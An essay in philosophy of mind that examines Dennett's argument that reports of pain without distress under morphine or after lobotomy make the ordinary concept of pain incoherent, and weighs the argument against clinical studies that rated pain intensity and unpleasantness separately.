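# Whether dissociations of pain undermine the ordinary concept of pain

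## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Some people say they are in pain but do not mind it. These reports come from patients who have taken morphine or had a lobotomy (surgery that cuts connections in the frontal lobes of the brain), and from a few people with particular brain injuries. Such reports of pain without the usual distress or aversion are called reactive dissociations. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain*, used them to argue against the ordinary concept of pain, the one people use in everyday talk and thought, as opposed to a clinical or scientific definition. He argued that people's expectations of pain are incompatible, so no theory of pain, and no robot built to one, could satisfy them all. Some of his critics keep the concept by treating pain as made of separable parts and saying which of them the word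 "pain" requires (a component view). Eliminativists about pain would give up the concept or the term, in science, in everyday life or in both.

Dennett writes that patients given morphine commonly report that their pain is as strong as before but no longer bothers them. He adds that people of every degree of sophistication report this, in many different wordings, which makes it hard to attribute to one person's odd choice of words.

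Being bothered seems to be most of what pain is, whereas a noise is loud whether or not anyone minds it. This makes it hard to interpret a patient on morphine who reports being in pain but not minding it. Either the patient has a pain that does not bother them, or they are wrong about being in pain, which is a mistake we hardly expect a fully awake adult to make. Dennett considers whether the patient might instead have lost their grasp of the word "pain", but finds no evidence that morphine or lobotomy affects people's vocabulary in this way. More physiology would not obviously help either. He points out that an account of how morphine acts on the nervous system could explain the effect and still leave open whether to call it pain without aversion, or no pain together with a peculiar belief.

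### One burned finger

When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat, and signals travel to the spinal cord and on to the brain. This is nociception, the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. The hand may jerk back through a spinal reflex that does not need the higher brain centres. Such reflexes persist in patients under some general anaesthetics, who on the usual view feel nothing. Pain can also occur without damage at the place where a person feels it, as when someone who has lost a leg feels pain in the missing foot. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, therefore treat pain and nociception as different phenomena and warn that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons.

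A burnt finger ordinarily hurts. The sensory component of the experience gives its location, intensity and quality. It is in the fingertip, it is strong, and it burns and later throbs. A person could report all of this as neutrally as the position and brightness of a lamp. The affective component is how unpleasant the experience feels. The motivational component is the urge to pull the hand away, hold the finger under the tap, keep it from touching anything, and make the feeling stop.

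People can distinguish a pain's intensity from its unpleasantness in their reports, although the two are easy to confuse because they normally increase together. A hotter pan, for example, normally causes a pain that is both more intense and more unpleasant. Dennett imagines someone who has been treated for a low tolerance of pain. Afterwards, this person might say that the dentist's drill hurts as intensely as ever but is now easy to stand, or that it no longer hurts as much. These are different claims, and the morphine patient's report resembles the first.

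Experimenters ask people to rate the intensity of a sensation and its unpleasantness separately. Price and colleagues (1985), in *A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia*, did this with heat of 45 to 51°C, applied for five seconds at a time. The two lower doses of morphine reliably reduced the unpleasantness but not the intensity, while the highest dose reduced both. But the patient in the hospital bed seems to be claiming more than a reduction in unpleasantness.

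Many writers group the affective and motivational components of pain together as "affective-motivational", but there are reasons to keep them apart, at least at first. A cook who burns a finger on a busy evening may find it thoroughly unpleasant and still keep holding the pan. This doesn't show that unpleasantness can occur without motivation, because the cook may be overriding an urge to let go. Whether the two can really separate depends partly on what unpleasantness is. The *Pain* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older view, which David Armstrong held in the 1960s, that the painfulness of a pain consists in its power to evoke an immediate desire for the experience to stop. If that is right, the affective component is hardly separate from the motivational one. The entry's objection is that this seems to reverse the explanation, since people want the feeling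 to stop because it is unpleasant.

Later that evening the finger still throbs, and the burned person worries that the blister will get infected or that it will hurt all night. This is secondary distress, the worry and suffering over what a pain means or how long it will last. It differs from immediate unpleasantness, because a doctor who promised that the finger would be fine by Friday could remove most of the worry without making the fingertip feel any less unpleasant.

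The distinction matters because a patient who says "it doesn't bother me" could mean that the pain has stopped being unpleasant altogether, or that it is as unpleasant as ever from moment to moment but they have stopped dwelling on it. A pain with no unpleasantness might threaten someone's concept of pain, but relief from worry does not. Evidence is needed to tell which of the two a patient has, and the answer may differ between morphine and pain asymbolia, a rare condition after brain damage in which people say that a stimulus is painful but show little or no aversion to it.

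### The official definition

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main scientific body in the field, adopted a definition of pain in 1979 and revised it in 2020. Raja and colleagues give the current definition as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". The pain in the burned finger fits this definition because it is associated with tissue damage, and the pain in the missing foot fits because it resembles pain associated with such damage.

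The IASP's definition calls pain "unpleasant" without qualification, so an experience that is not unpleasant does not count as pain, even if it burns or throbs. According to the notes to the 1979 version, pain is always unpleasant, and experiences that resemble pain but are not unpleasant, such as pricking, should not be called pain. The 2020 notes leave that sentence out, though the definition keeps the word "unpleasant". A draft that the association's task force published in 2019 used "aversive" instead, which Raja and colleagues explain as negative affect that leads to a change in motivation. The task force went back to "unpleasant" after readers complained that "aversive" was hard to understand and translate. Some also pointed out that people, such as athletes, do not always avoid pain even though it is unpleasant.

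If the morphine patient's experience has lost all its unpleasantness, the definition implies that the patient is not in pain. Yet according to one of the 2020 notes, others should respect a person's report of an experience as pain. (According to the 2019 draft, they should also accept the report.) The definition and the note don't flatly contradict each other, because one can respect a report without believing it, but this distinction is little help to a nurse who has to decide whether to record pain on the chart.

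The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) chose the wording of its definition of pain for research and care, and could change it. Its vote can't settle what people outside the association mean by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the 1979 version to capture the dominant strand in common sense, which treats pain as an experience and not as a physical condition of the body part that hurts. It also suggests that unpleasantness is part of the common-sense picture. The definition is therefore some evidence about the ordinary concept, but it is weak because experts drafted it.

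### Essential and usual features

A feature is essential to a concept if nothing could fall under the concept without it. Having three sides is essential to the concept of a triangle, so a four-sided figure is not a triangle. Ripe lemons are usually yellow, but one that stayed green would still be a lemon, even if every ripe lemon before it had been yellow. Similarly, the fact that burned fingers, toothaches and headaches are practically always unpleasant does not show that unpleasantness is essential to the concept of pain.

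The dispute over the morphine reports centres on two claims about what is essential:

- The awfulness claim is that, necessarily, every pain is awful to the one who has it.
- The incorrigibility claim is that, necessarily, anyone who believes that they are in pain is in pain.

With "necessarily" in both claims, one genuine pain that is not awful refutes the awfulness claim, and one person who wrongly believes that they are in pain refutes the incorrigibility claim. If the word were "usually", the morphine patient would be only a medical curiosity. Dennett holds that both claims have deep roots in ordinary thought and that the morphine reports bring them into conflict.

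He also has a more general reason for distrusting claims about what is essential to pain. Much of his paper consists of a diagram of how the nervous system might process pain, with boxes for perception, belief, desire, memory and action, connected by arrows. He writes that the aim is to "drive wedges of contingency between features" that people think inseparable because they normally occur together. Each arrow represents a causal link, and we can imagine any causal link breaking. For example, someone might feel a burn, locate it correctly and cry out without wanting it to end.

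When we imagine the features of pain separating, however, we do not always know how to describe the result. Dennett quotes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe of a person who says their foot is sore and points to it, but nurses their hand and does not object when others handle the foot roughly. Anscombe commented that it would be difficult to guess what this person could mean. So while some connections between the features of pain may be looser than they look, others may be part of what makes talk of pain intelligible.

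A property can be essential to a thing without being part of the ordinary concept of it. On a common view, nothing could be water without being H2O, but people had the concept of water long before they had chemistry. Likewise, neuroscientists might find out what all pains have in common in the brain, but this would not by itself show what people ordinarily mean by "pain".

### Three ways to undermine a concept

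A concept may contradict itself. Imagine a barber who lives in a village and shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. If he shaves himself, he is not one of the people he shaves, and if he does not, he is. No such barber could exist, and we can know this from the description alone. If the ordinary concept of pain contradicted itself in this way, nothing could be a pain, whatever happened in the brain of the person with the burned finger.

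Alternatively, the concept may be consistent but apply to nothing. Thinkers once explained life by an *élan vital*, a special force found only in living things. The idea wasn't contradictory, but living things turned out to work without such a force. Dennett uses this example in another essay, *Quining Qualia*, where he remarks that one could keep the term as a name for DNA, but that this would be foolish because the term is now regarded with suspicion. If the concept of pain is empty in this way, the burned person still undergoes something, and it may be as bad as they think, but it lacks some feature that the concept requires.

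Finally, the concept may be sound while people hold a false belief about the things it applies to. Many people used to think that whales were fish. After zoologists corrected them, people kept using the word "whale" for the same animals. Similarly, people may have believed that every pain is unpleasant when a few are not.

Whether a discovery shows that nothing falls under a concept or only corrects a belief depends on which features are essential to the concept. If being a fish had been essential to the concept of a whale, zoologists would have discovered that there are no whales. If awfulness is essential to the concept of pain, a morphine patient whose experience is no longer awful is not in pain, but someone with a burned finger still is, so this one strange case does not make the concept empty. For the concept to be empty, it would need an essential feature that no experience has, not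 even an ordinary burn. Complete protection from error might be such a feature, if people can sometimes be mistaken even about ordinary pains. The concept would contradict itself if its essential features could not all hold together.

None of these outcomes would mean that burning a finger does not hurt. Dennett calls the conclusion that no one ever feels pain "outrageous" and rejects it. He objects instead to the ordinary concept of pain.

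The dispute is about whether reports of pain without distress show that the ordinary concept of pain is contradictory, that it applies to nothing, or only that people have believed something false about pain. If the concept is at fault, a further question is whether people should repair it or give it up.

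## Dennett's argument that the ordinary concept is incoherent

Dennett examines the concept of pain by trying to design a machine that feels it, in response to an imagined sceptic who thinks no machine could. The design requires a theory of pain, so he spends much of the paper, which is also a chapter of his essay collection *Brainstorms*, assembling one from physiology, the practice of anaesthetists and what patients tell their doctors. The resulting flow chart can accommodate most of what people report about pain, but none of its boxes represents pain itself.

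### From the fingertip to speech

Two kinds of nerve fibre carry signals from the receptors in a burned finger. C-fibres seem to transmit mostly slow, deep, aching pains, while A-fibres are more involved in sharp, stabbing ones. The signals then reach a gate in the spinal cord. Melzack and Wall (1965), in *Pain Mechanisms*, proposed that such a control system adjusts the input from the skin before it leads to any perception or response. At the time, some scientists thought pain was a separate sense with its own nerves, like vision, and others thought it came from intense stimulation of receptors not specific to pain.

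At the gate, A-fibre activity dampens the effect of the C-fibres, and signals from the brain can dampen it further. On this theory, rubbing a sore spot helps because it increases A-fibre activity.

Signals that pass the gate take two routes through the brain. The "old low path", as Dennett calls it, runs through the limbic system, which evolved early. He draws this system as including the reticular formation, which also evolved early and controls arousal. The "new high path" runs through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the neocortex. The high path lets the burned person tell where the burn is and what it feels like, and the low path makes them averse to it. Dennett calls this division orthodox and cites two findings in its favour. Direct stimulation of the reticular and limbic systems produces strong aversion, whereas when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed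 cortex, he got many different effects but almost no pain.

The chart puts the sensory component of pain on one route and both the affective and motivational components on the other. If unpleasantness can also separate from the urge to pull the hand away, the chart is too coarse to show it.

Dennett admits that his diagram follows the anatomy only as far as these two paths, and the remaining boxes stand for functions of the brain rather than places in it. A filter on the high path turns pain signals down when the person attends to something else, such as a film. The signals then go to perceptual analysis, where the brain interprets them. Both paths have arrows to a box for memory and belief, because people in pain normally believe that they are in pain and remember it later. Both also have arrows to a box for goals and desires, because pain strongly affects what people want to do. Another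 arrow carries "noise" to a reasoning unit, since pain makes it hard to think clearly. The last boxes organise action, including speech, and drive the muscles, though reflexes bypass nearly all of the system.

Dennett warns that the model is sketchy and might need major revision. Most of the argument that follows would still hold after such a revision, because it depends less on how the model's parts are connected than on the possibility of breaking those connections.

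### Why no box is the pain

The obvious way to repair the chart is to add a box for pain. It would best fit between perceptual analysis and the higher control centres, since pain seems to result from interpreting the signals and to cause what people do about them. Dennett replies that if the box only passes signals along, then pain was already on the chart without a box of its own. If the box is supposed to contribute the terrible feeling itself, it is hard to see how drawing it helps. He suggests, not seriously, putting two little men inside, one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light goes on. There would then be pain in the box, but the little man would feel it, not the person with the burned finger.

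Dennett accepts some explanations that treat parts of the brain as little men. Psychologists can usefully treat part of the brain as if it used overlap and perspective to work out how far away a tree is, even though the person looking at the tree never does this. With pain, however, it matters that the person has it. People believe things, want things and hurt, and the chart describes the machinery that makes this possible, which Dennett calls the sub-personal level. Looking for pain among the boxes confuses the personal level with the sub-personal one. Melzack and Wall had already rejected a pain centre on anatomical grounds. They called the concept "pure fiction" unless virtually the whole brain counts as the centre, because so many regions take part in pain perception.

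To answer the objection that the chart leaves out a feeling that needs no arrows because it has no effects, Dennett asks us to imagine a person who fits the chart perfectly but lacks that feeling. This person believes they are in pain when they touch a hot pan. Torture works on them, and they take aspirin gladly and describe the relief. Dennett says he would not want to have to tell them how fortunate they are. He concedes that he has loaded the description. The example shows how little of pain would be left if everything in the chart were taken away, though it doesn't refute anyone who is sure that the person is missing something.

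Dennett instead considers whether pain is some combination of the elements already in the account. This answer would be satisfying if those elements always occurred together, because it would then hardly matter which of them the combination had to include.

### Breaking the arrows

Some of the usual causal connections involving pain have failed in real patients. In the 1940s some doctors used curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for major surgery because they wrongly believed it was a general anaesthetic. The patients lay still, but when the drug wore off they complained bitterly that they had been conscious throughout and had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until one doctor underwent an elaborate test under curare and confirmed their account. So excruciating pain can occur without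 any pain behaviour.

Dennett then adds an imaginary second drug, which does not affect experience during the operation but later erases all memory of it. Patients who received both drugs would not move during the operation, and afterwards they would remember nothing to complain about. Most people feel that this would be no substitute for an anaesthetic, so they evidently don't think an experience has to be remembered later to be a pain.

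Other dissociations are hypothetical. Someone might say they are in pain, locate it consistently, and writhe and cry when beaten, yet be immune to torture because the pain does not affect their goals. Dennett wonders whether masochists are like this, or whether the signal to their goal box has its sign reversed, so that they seek pain out.

Dennett's hypnosis example bears on the incorrigibility claim. A hypnotist tells one person that on waking they will have a pain in the wrist, and tells another that on waking they will *believe* that they have a pain in the wrist. Suppose that both suggestions work. If believing that one is in pain suffices for being in pain, both people are in pain, and the two suggestions have the same result. Dennett thinks that even if we knew exactly which boxes hypnosis affects, we could not say whether the two people differ, except in extreme cases. Nearly everyone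 would agree that there was no pain if the person said they were in pain but showed no other sign of it, and that there was pain if the wrist swelled up.

Dennett partly acknowledges a difficulty with his chart. He labels the boxes with everyday words, and he says that using them was "taking a liberty". We can easily imagine cutting the arrow between two boxes, but once the state in the "belief" box no longer has its usual influence on desire and action, someone may doubt that it is still the belief that one is in pain. We cannot settle this from the chart, and the same doubt arises about the patients on morphine.

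### Morphine, nitrous oxide and lobotomy

Dennett's examples of pain without the usual aversion, an effect he calls "reactive disassociation", come mainly from morphine and related drugs. He also cites lobotomy and nitrous oxide (laughing gas) in doses too small to make people unconscious. He claims that all the common painkillers except aspirin produce the effect. He also notes that some researchers found the effects of morphine and lobotomy similar enough to describe morphine as a reversible, chemical lobotomy.

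Dennett does not mention pain asymbolia in his discussion of these reports, and *Brainstorms* has no index entry for it. Later writers brought it into the dispute, so his original argument has to be judged on the cases of patients who had drugs or surgery.

On the chart, morphine mostly affects the old low path and leaves the new high path in working order. That fits a patient who can still say where the pain is and how strong it is. But Dennett also reports that morphine's effect depends on when it is given, which the chart doesn't immediately explain. Patients who get morphine before surgery say afterwards that they felt no pain, although they were not numb. Patients who get it when they are already in pain say that the pain continues but that they don't mind it. Dennett suggests that in patients already in pain, signals on the low path have primed perceptual analysis to interpret what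 arrives as pain, and that this priming persists despite the drug's effect on the path. This is a guess, but if it is right, the brain of a patient on morphine can go on classifying signals as pain after the low path's aversive contribution has gone.

These patients report that the pain is "as intense as ever". Dennett does not think they can establish this by comparing the present pain with a remembered quality of painfulness, a sort of justification he calls bogus. But an investigator might find that the early processes that normally vary with reported intensity were unchanged, while the effects on goals and memory had shrunk. This would support the patients' way of talking, at least indirectly. A drop in the early processes would not clearly count against it. When a friend walks away, the friend's image on the retina shrinks, but we don't conclude that people are wrong when they report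 that the friend looks the same size.

### Pains that nobody feels

Before discussing incorrigibility and awfulness, Dennett describes another conflict in the way people talk about pain. If a patient feels nothing while the dentist drills, most of us would say that there is no pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "an air of paradox" in talk of unfelt pains, since a pain that its owner does not feel seems not to exist.

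Yet people also talk as if pains could go on unfelt. Dennett cites a textbook that describes nitrous oxide as making a person "insensible to pain". Taken literally, this suggests that the pain is there and the gas keeps the person from noticing it, as a blindfold keeps someone from noticing flashing lights. The same textbook lists the gas among the analgesics, drugs that prevent pain. People accept both descriptions without objection. Similarly, we describe some people as congenitally insensitive to pain, but we still suppose that we have a duty not to cause them pain.

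His oddest example comes from the treatment of morphine overdose. Patients in excruciating pain can safely take two to four times the usual dose, but if the pain suddenly stops, the same dose may poison them. One remedy was to slap or punch the patient, on the principle that "pain is the antidote for morphine poisoning", which Dennett quotes from an 1883 source. If the pain counteracts the morphine, the morphine can't have stopped the pain from occurring. Dennett answers the objection that the maxim is really about stimulation that would normally hurt by saying that it mentions pain, and that people have no trouble understanding it as it stands.

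These idioms may prove little. Being immune to measles doesn't mean having measles without noticing, and being "insensible to pain" may likewise mean only that a person can't be made to hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that the two ways of talking have equal standing. If John has an injured thigh but has taken a perfectly effective painkiller, identifying his pain with the condition of his thigh would imply that he is still in pain, which the entry takes to be intuitively wrong. In other words, when people consider a case, they usually take pain to be the experience rather than the bodily condition.

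Dennett thinks a small stipulation could repair this conflict, much as one could tidy up the relation between counting pains ("a pain in my arm") and measuring pain ("more pain than yesterday"). He would rule that an unfelt pain is not a pain, for a reason drawn from the chart. Soldiers with serious wounds, waiting in the safety of a field hospital, often show no discomfort from them and then complain bitterly when someone takes blood clumsily. What the stimulus means to the soldier evidently affects whether it hurts. This and the timing effect of morphine persuade Dennett that pain normally occurs only after the brain has interpreted the incoming signals. He recognizes that it doesn't feel that way to the sufferer, for whom pain is a "brute presence" with very little thinking in it.

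But interpreting a signal has many effects. The brain might count as having interpreted a signal as pain once the person is disposed to say "I'm in pain", or only if the signal also has its usual effects on memory, desire and action. Dennett answers that we can only decide which effects are essential, and that the intuitions we would need to guide the decision are in disarray.

### The derivation

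Consider one patient with one wound, who has had morphine, and three statements about them:

- B: the patient believes that they are in pain.
- P: the patient is in pain.
- A: the patient is undergoing something awful.

(A has to be about the experience that the patient calls pain. Someone in a hospital bed may well be undergoing other awful things, such as nausea or fear, and these are beside the point.)

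The argument then runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if B, then P. This is the incorrigibility claim.
2. Necessarily, if P, then A. This is the awfulness claim.
3. So, necessarily, if B, then A.
4. But it is possible that B is true and A is not, and patients on morphine are actual examples.

The first two lines imply the third. In any possible situation where B is true, P is true by the incorrigibility claim, so A is true by the awfulness claim. The fourth line describes a possible situation where B is true and A is false, so the four lines cannot all be true.

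In symbols, with □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", □(B → P) and □(P → A) entail □(B → A). This is equivalent to ¬◇(B ∧ ¬A), which contradicts the fourth line, ◇(B ∧ ¬A).

To support the awfulness claim, Dennett points out that people who think we can't be wrong about our pains usually think the same of other sensations, such as itches. Incorrigibility therefore can't be what distinguishes pains, so some other feature must, and awfulness seems to him "as good a candidate as any". This argument is weak, because a sensation's burning, stabbing or throbbing quality is also a candidate, and morphine patients say they still feel that quality. The awfulness claim has to rest mainly on its intuitive appeal.

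Dennett's case for the fourth line is better. To believe something is to be in a state that disposes one to say and do certain things, and such a state is not itself awful. He sees no logical reason why someone couldn't be in that state while nothing awful was happening. The argument needs only this possibility, not actual patients, but the patients make the possibility much harder to dismiss as a philosopher's invention.

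He adds that appealing to what people say instead of what they believe does not help. If sincerely saying "I'm in pain" and understanding the words guaranteed pain, the morphine reports would pose the problem even more directly, because the patients undoubtedly say it.

One can also set up the conflict from another of the patient's beliefs, that the pain is not awful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader authority that people seem to have, which extends to what their pains are like, including how sharp, intense and unpleasant they are. If this authority is complete, the patient's belief must be true, and the awfulness claim is therefore false. In Dennett's version the belief that has to be true is "I am in pain", and the absence of anything awful is a separate premise, which someone could dispute. The broader version derives that premise from the patient's belief, but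 it needs a stronger assumption, since a person might be unable to be wrong about whether they are in pain and still misjudge how bad it is.

### Four ways out

To avoid the contradiction, one has to reject the incorrigibility claim, the awfulness claim, or one of the two claims about the patient in the fourth line.

Rejecting the incorrigibility claim means allowing that people can believe they are in pain when they are not. The patient on morphine can then be one of them. Dennett recommends giving up the incorrigibility claim, but he would also give up every other supposedly essential feature of pain and leave brain scientists to find out what pains are.

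If we reject the awfulness claim, we can believe the patient and accept that they have a pain that is not awful. Dennett seems oddly sympathetic to this. In a footnote he agrees with the philosopher Roger Trigg that having a very intense pain without disliking it would be abnormal but not conceptually impossible. But if the concept allows an intense pain that the person does not dislike, it is hard to see how it could also require every pain to be awful. In another footnote he sides with George Pitcher, who held that the debate over whether all pains are unpleasant "has no winner", and this fits much better with Dennett's view that our intuitions conflict. Perhaps he would say that Trigg is right about the concept we ought to have, but he doesn't say so, and a critic could reasonably use the remark about Trigg against him.

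One may also deny that patients on morphine believe they are in pain. Dennett calls this the "heroic line" because it implies that patients are mistaken about their own beliefs. He finds it defensible but does not recommend it.

The remaining option is to insist that the patients do undergo something awful. Dennett says almost nothing about this option, though it is less strange than it sounds. He treats what is "awful", what is "abhorrent" and what a patient minds as interchangeable, but a patient who has stopped minding might have lost only their secondary distress. In the experiment by Price and colleagues, the lower doses of morphine reduced the unpleasantness of the heat but did not abolish it. So "nothing awful" may be an exaggeration for many real patients.

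However, showing that actual patients still feel something awful, or don't quite believe they are in pain, would not be enough to save both claims. The claims are about what is necessary, so both can be true only if no one, on any drug, could believe they were in pain without feeling something awful. Clinical findings can show that the examples are poor, but they can't by themselves show that better ones are impossible.

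### What it would take for the concept to be incoherent

So far the argument shows that at least one of several plausible statements is false. But people hold incompatible beliefs about many things without having defective concepts of them. The concept of pain is at fault only if both the incorrigibility claim and the awfulness claim are part of it.

Two common beliefs about pain are that pains are always awful and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. If only one of them is part of the ordinary concept, the patient on morphine shows only that the other is false, and the concept is still coherent.

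If both claims belong to the concept, the problem extends beyond the patient to ordinary cases such as a burned finger. The state of the person with the burned finger counts as pain only if nobody could wrongly believe that they were in it and nobody could be in it without undergoing something awful. But if someone can believe that they are in pain while undergoing nothing awful, no state meets both conditions. The burn would then not count as pain, however much it hurt. This is how Dennett reaches the conclusion, which he rejects, that no one ever feels pain.

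Even then, "incoherent" is a slightly strong word. Unlike the story of the village barber, which contradicts itself, the two claims about pain conflict only if one adds that the belief can occur without anything awful. Dennett regards this addition as obvious on reflection, and if it is, the concept practically contradicts itself. Someone who accepts the addition only because of clinical cases might prefer to say that the concept is consistent but that nothing could satisfy it.

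Dennett argues that both claims are part of the ordinary concept of pain. He grants that if the intuitions responsible for the contradiction were "peripheral and unbuttressed", we could drop them and keep a consistent core, but he thinks these two are too well entrenched for that. He also holds that the content of an ordinary concept can be found only in the intuitions people share, and that these remain "constitutive employments of" the concept even when they contradict each other.

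The weakest step is from the claim that a belief is entrenched to the claim that it is essential to the concept. People once firmly believed that whales were fish, and they still had a concept of whales after they gave that belief up. The entrenchment of a claim about pain shows that people would be reluctant to abandon it, but not that they would have to stop talking about pain if they did. To illustrate the awfulness claim, Dennett quotes a line that calls pain "perfect misery, the worst of evils", which may describe the pain of a kidney stone but hardly fits that of a paper cut. He also offers no evidence of how people other than philosophers, doctors and their patients would describe someone who reports a pain and does not mind it. He relies on his own sense of English usage, which is rather weak support for a claim about everybody's concept.

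## What patients report after morphine, lobotomy or hypnosis

Dennett's argument requires a person who believes they are in pain while nothing awful is happening to them. The doctors who collected the reports rarely checked both conditions, because they mostly wanted to know which drug or operation relieved suffering. A patient who stops asking for morphine may no longer be in pain, and one who still hurts but has stopped worrying may find the pain as unpleasant as before.

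Separate ratings of intensity and unpleasantness come closer to checking both whether patients believe they are in pain and whether the pain has stopped being unpleasant. A high intensity rating is fairly good evidence that they believe they are in pain. The unpleasantness rating would have to be about zero, not merely lower than before, to show that the unpleasantness has gone.

### Beecher and the surgical wards

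Much of the clinical case goes back to Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard and the Massachusetts General Hospital, whose work Dennett cites. *Prototype for the Quantitative Study of Subjective Responses* (1957) reviewed 106 years of experiments. In it, Beecher divided pain into an "original sensation" and the mind's processing of it, which he called the reaction component. He concluded that painkillers act mainly, and perhaps only, on the reaction component. He thought this might be the study's most surprising idea, and he urged researchers to look for drugs that change the reaction instead of dulling the sensation.

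Beecher held that the pain a person perceives always includes some of the processing as well as the original sensation. A drug that acts on the reaction component could therefore change how strong the pain feels without changing the signals from the wound. This differs slightly from Dennett's account, in which patients have the same pain but mind it less. Beecher conceded that nobody had yet satisfactorily separated the sensation and reaction components by experiment. His conclusion fits both patients who say that it hurts as much as ever but they don't mind and patients who say that it hurts less.

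In *Pain Relief with Hypnotic Doses of Barbiturates and a Hypothesis*, Keats and Beecher (1950) start from a conflict between laboratory findings and their own experience with barbiturates, a family of sedatives. ("Hypnotic" here means sleep-inducing and is not related to hypnosis.) Several laboratories had found that barbiturates gave people no significant protection against pain produced by experiment, so doctors learned that small doses hardly relieve pain. Keats and Beecher had seen different results in patients already in acute or chronic pain. Dennett cites this paper when he reports the comparison between morphine and a reversible lobotomy.

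If a sedative does nothing for a volunteer in a laboratory but helps someone recovering from surgery, an obvious explanation is that the surgical patient was frightened and the sedative calmed them. That would be relief from secondary distress, which gives no reason to think the wound itself stopped feeling unpleasant. A few pages after citing Keats and Beecher, Dennett himself writes that barbiturates in doses too small to cause sleep do not relieve pain at all.

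Placebos are dummy drugs with no relevant chemical effect. Beecher (1955) called them an indispensable tool for studying the reaction component, since they cannot dull a sensation chemically. But a patient who feels better after taking one may have less pain, or the same pain and less concern about it. Dennett makes nearly the same point when he says that a physiological theory could explain the placebo effect without settling whether the patient's new belief causes the absence of pain or amounts to it.

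The wounded soldiers whom Beecher observed are a poor comparison for the morphine patients, though the two groups are sometimes mentioned together. According to Melzack and Wall, the soldiers denied being in pain, rather than saying that they were in pain and did not mind.

### Aspirin, and morphine before the pain begins

Dennett contrasts morphine with aspirin. He says aspirin works mainly in the injured tissue, where it counteracts bradykinin, a substance that keeps stimulating the nerve endings after the injury. People who take aspirin say that their pain has diminished or gone, whereas morphine, which works in the brain, supposedly changes only how much people mind the pain.

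Pharmacologists now explain aspirin differently. It blocks the production of prostaglandins, which make nerve endings more responsive to bradykinin and other irritants. This hardly affects the contrast, because much of the drug's action is still outside the brain. The claim about morphine is more doubtful. Morphine acts on the brain but can also weaken incoming signals in the spinal cord, so it should make pain less intense too, at least in a large enough dose.

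Dennett also claims that morphine prevents pain if patients get it beforehand, but only stops them minding the pain if they get it after the pain has begun. He cites no experiment for this, and the results of the heat experiment by Price and colleagues do not fit it well. Each pulse of heat caused a new pain after the drug was already in the blood, so on Dennett's account nobody should have felt any pain. But at the lower doses people found the pain less unpleasant and about as intense as before, which is roughly what he expects when patients get the drug late.

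He could reply that the doses were small, or that earlier pulses had already primed the brain to interpret the heat as pain, much as he supposes an existing pain does. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the striking clinical claim unproven, because nobody has shown it with the dose and the priming held fixed. Surgical patients have usually had other drugs as well, so it is hard to attribute what they remember to the morphine.

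### Rating the two components separately

The doses in the heat experiment were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight, injected into a vein. For a 70-kilogram person, that is 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6 milligrams. The dissociation was still present at 4.2 milligrams, but at 5.6 milligrams intensity fell too.

A very brief pulse of heat causes a sharp first pain and then a slower second pain. At the highest dose, morphine also weakened both. It had an especially strong effect on the way second pain builds up when pulses arrive faster than about one every three seconds. A drug that altered only the patient's attitude to the sensation would not produce these sensory changes.

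Price and colleagues did not find a statistically reliable drop in intensity at the low dose, but that doesn't show that intensity was unchanged. The effect on both ratings grew with the dose, so it is quite possible that the low dose reduced intensity by too little for the experiment to detect.

*Morphine differentially affects the sensory and affective pain ratings* (Kupers, Adriaensen and colleagues, 1991) tested 20 people with chronic pain, who are much closer to Dennett's patients than healthy volunteers are. Each person received morphine on one occasion and salt water on another, and neither they nor the staff knew which was which. The dose was 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, nearly four times the highest dose in the heat experiment. Fourteen of the patients had neurogenic pain, which comes from damage to the nervous system. Six of them had damage in the brain or spinal cord, and eight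 had damage in the nerves outside them. On scales from 0 to 100, both groups rated their pain less unpleasant after morphine but no less intense. The remaining six patients had pain with no known cause, and morphine changed neither rating.

This is the best controlled evidence for Dennett's claim about morphine. The patients had real, lasting pain, and after a large dose they still rated it as intense but found it less unpleasant. However, the groups had only six and eight patients, so an experimenter could easily miss a modest fall in intensity. Neurogenic pain is also known for responding poorly to opioids, so the result may not extend to the surgical patients in the classic reports. The finding did not hold for the third group either, so it is hardly a general effect of morphine on people in pain.

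Richard Gracely, Ronald Dubner and Patricia McGrath (1979), in *Narcotic Analgesia*, gave volunteers fentanyl, a fast-acting opioid, stimulated the pulp of their teeth electrically, and measured intensity and unpleasantness separately. Fentanyl lowered the intensity but not the unpleasantness, the reverse of what Dennett leads one to expect. Opioids as a class therefore do not simply remove the unpleasantness of pain and spare the rest. Perhaps electric shocks to a tooth are unpleasant partly because they are strange and alarming, which depends little on how strong they feel.

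In patients with low back pain, fentanyl at doses of 0.8 and 1.1 micrograms per kilogram lowered ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness. The researchers used the same kind of heat pulses as in the morphine experiment, to compare the drug's effect on the heat pain with its effect on each patient's own back pain. The two ratings fell by nearly equal amounts for the heat, but unpleasantness fell further than intensity for the back pain.

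The larger fall in unpleasantness might mean that opioids have an additional effect on the emotional side of an illness. Or unpleasantness may depend more steeply on intensity when the pain is from one's own bad back than when it is from a harmless pulse of heat. A small drop in intensity would then bring a large drop in unpleasantness, even if the drug did not separately change how much people mind the pain. The researchers concluded that opioids make pain less unpleasant mainly by making it less intense. If they are right, some apparent dissociations in other experiments may come from a fall in intensity too small to detect.

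Clark, Janal and colleagues describe experiments that support the same conclusion using a different method, sensory decision theory, which separates how well people can tell stimuli apart from how willing they are to call one painful. Someone who is calm or eager to please may report less pain but still distinguish a hot probe from a slightly hotter one as well as ever. Morphine made people worse at telling painful stimuli apart, presumably because less information was reaching the higher parts of the brain. Losing this ability is a change in sensation, though not quite the same as feeling less intense pain, since two sounds can be equally loud and hard to distinguish.

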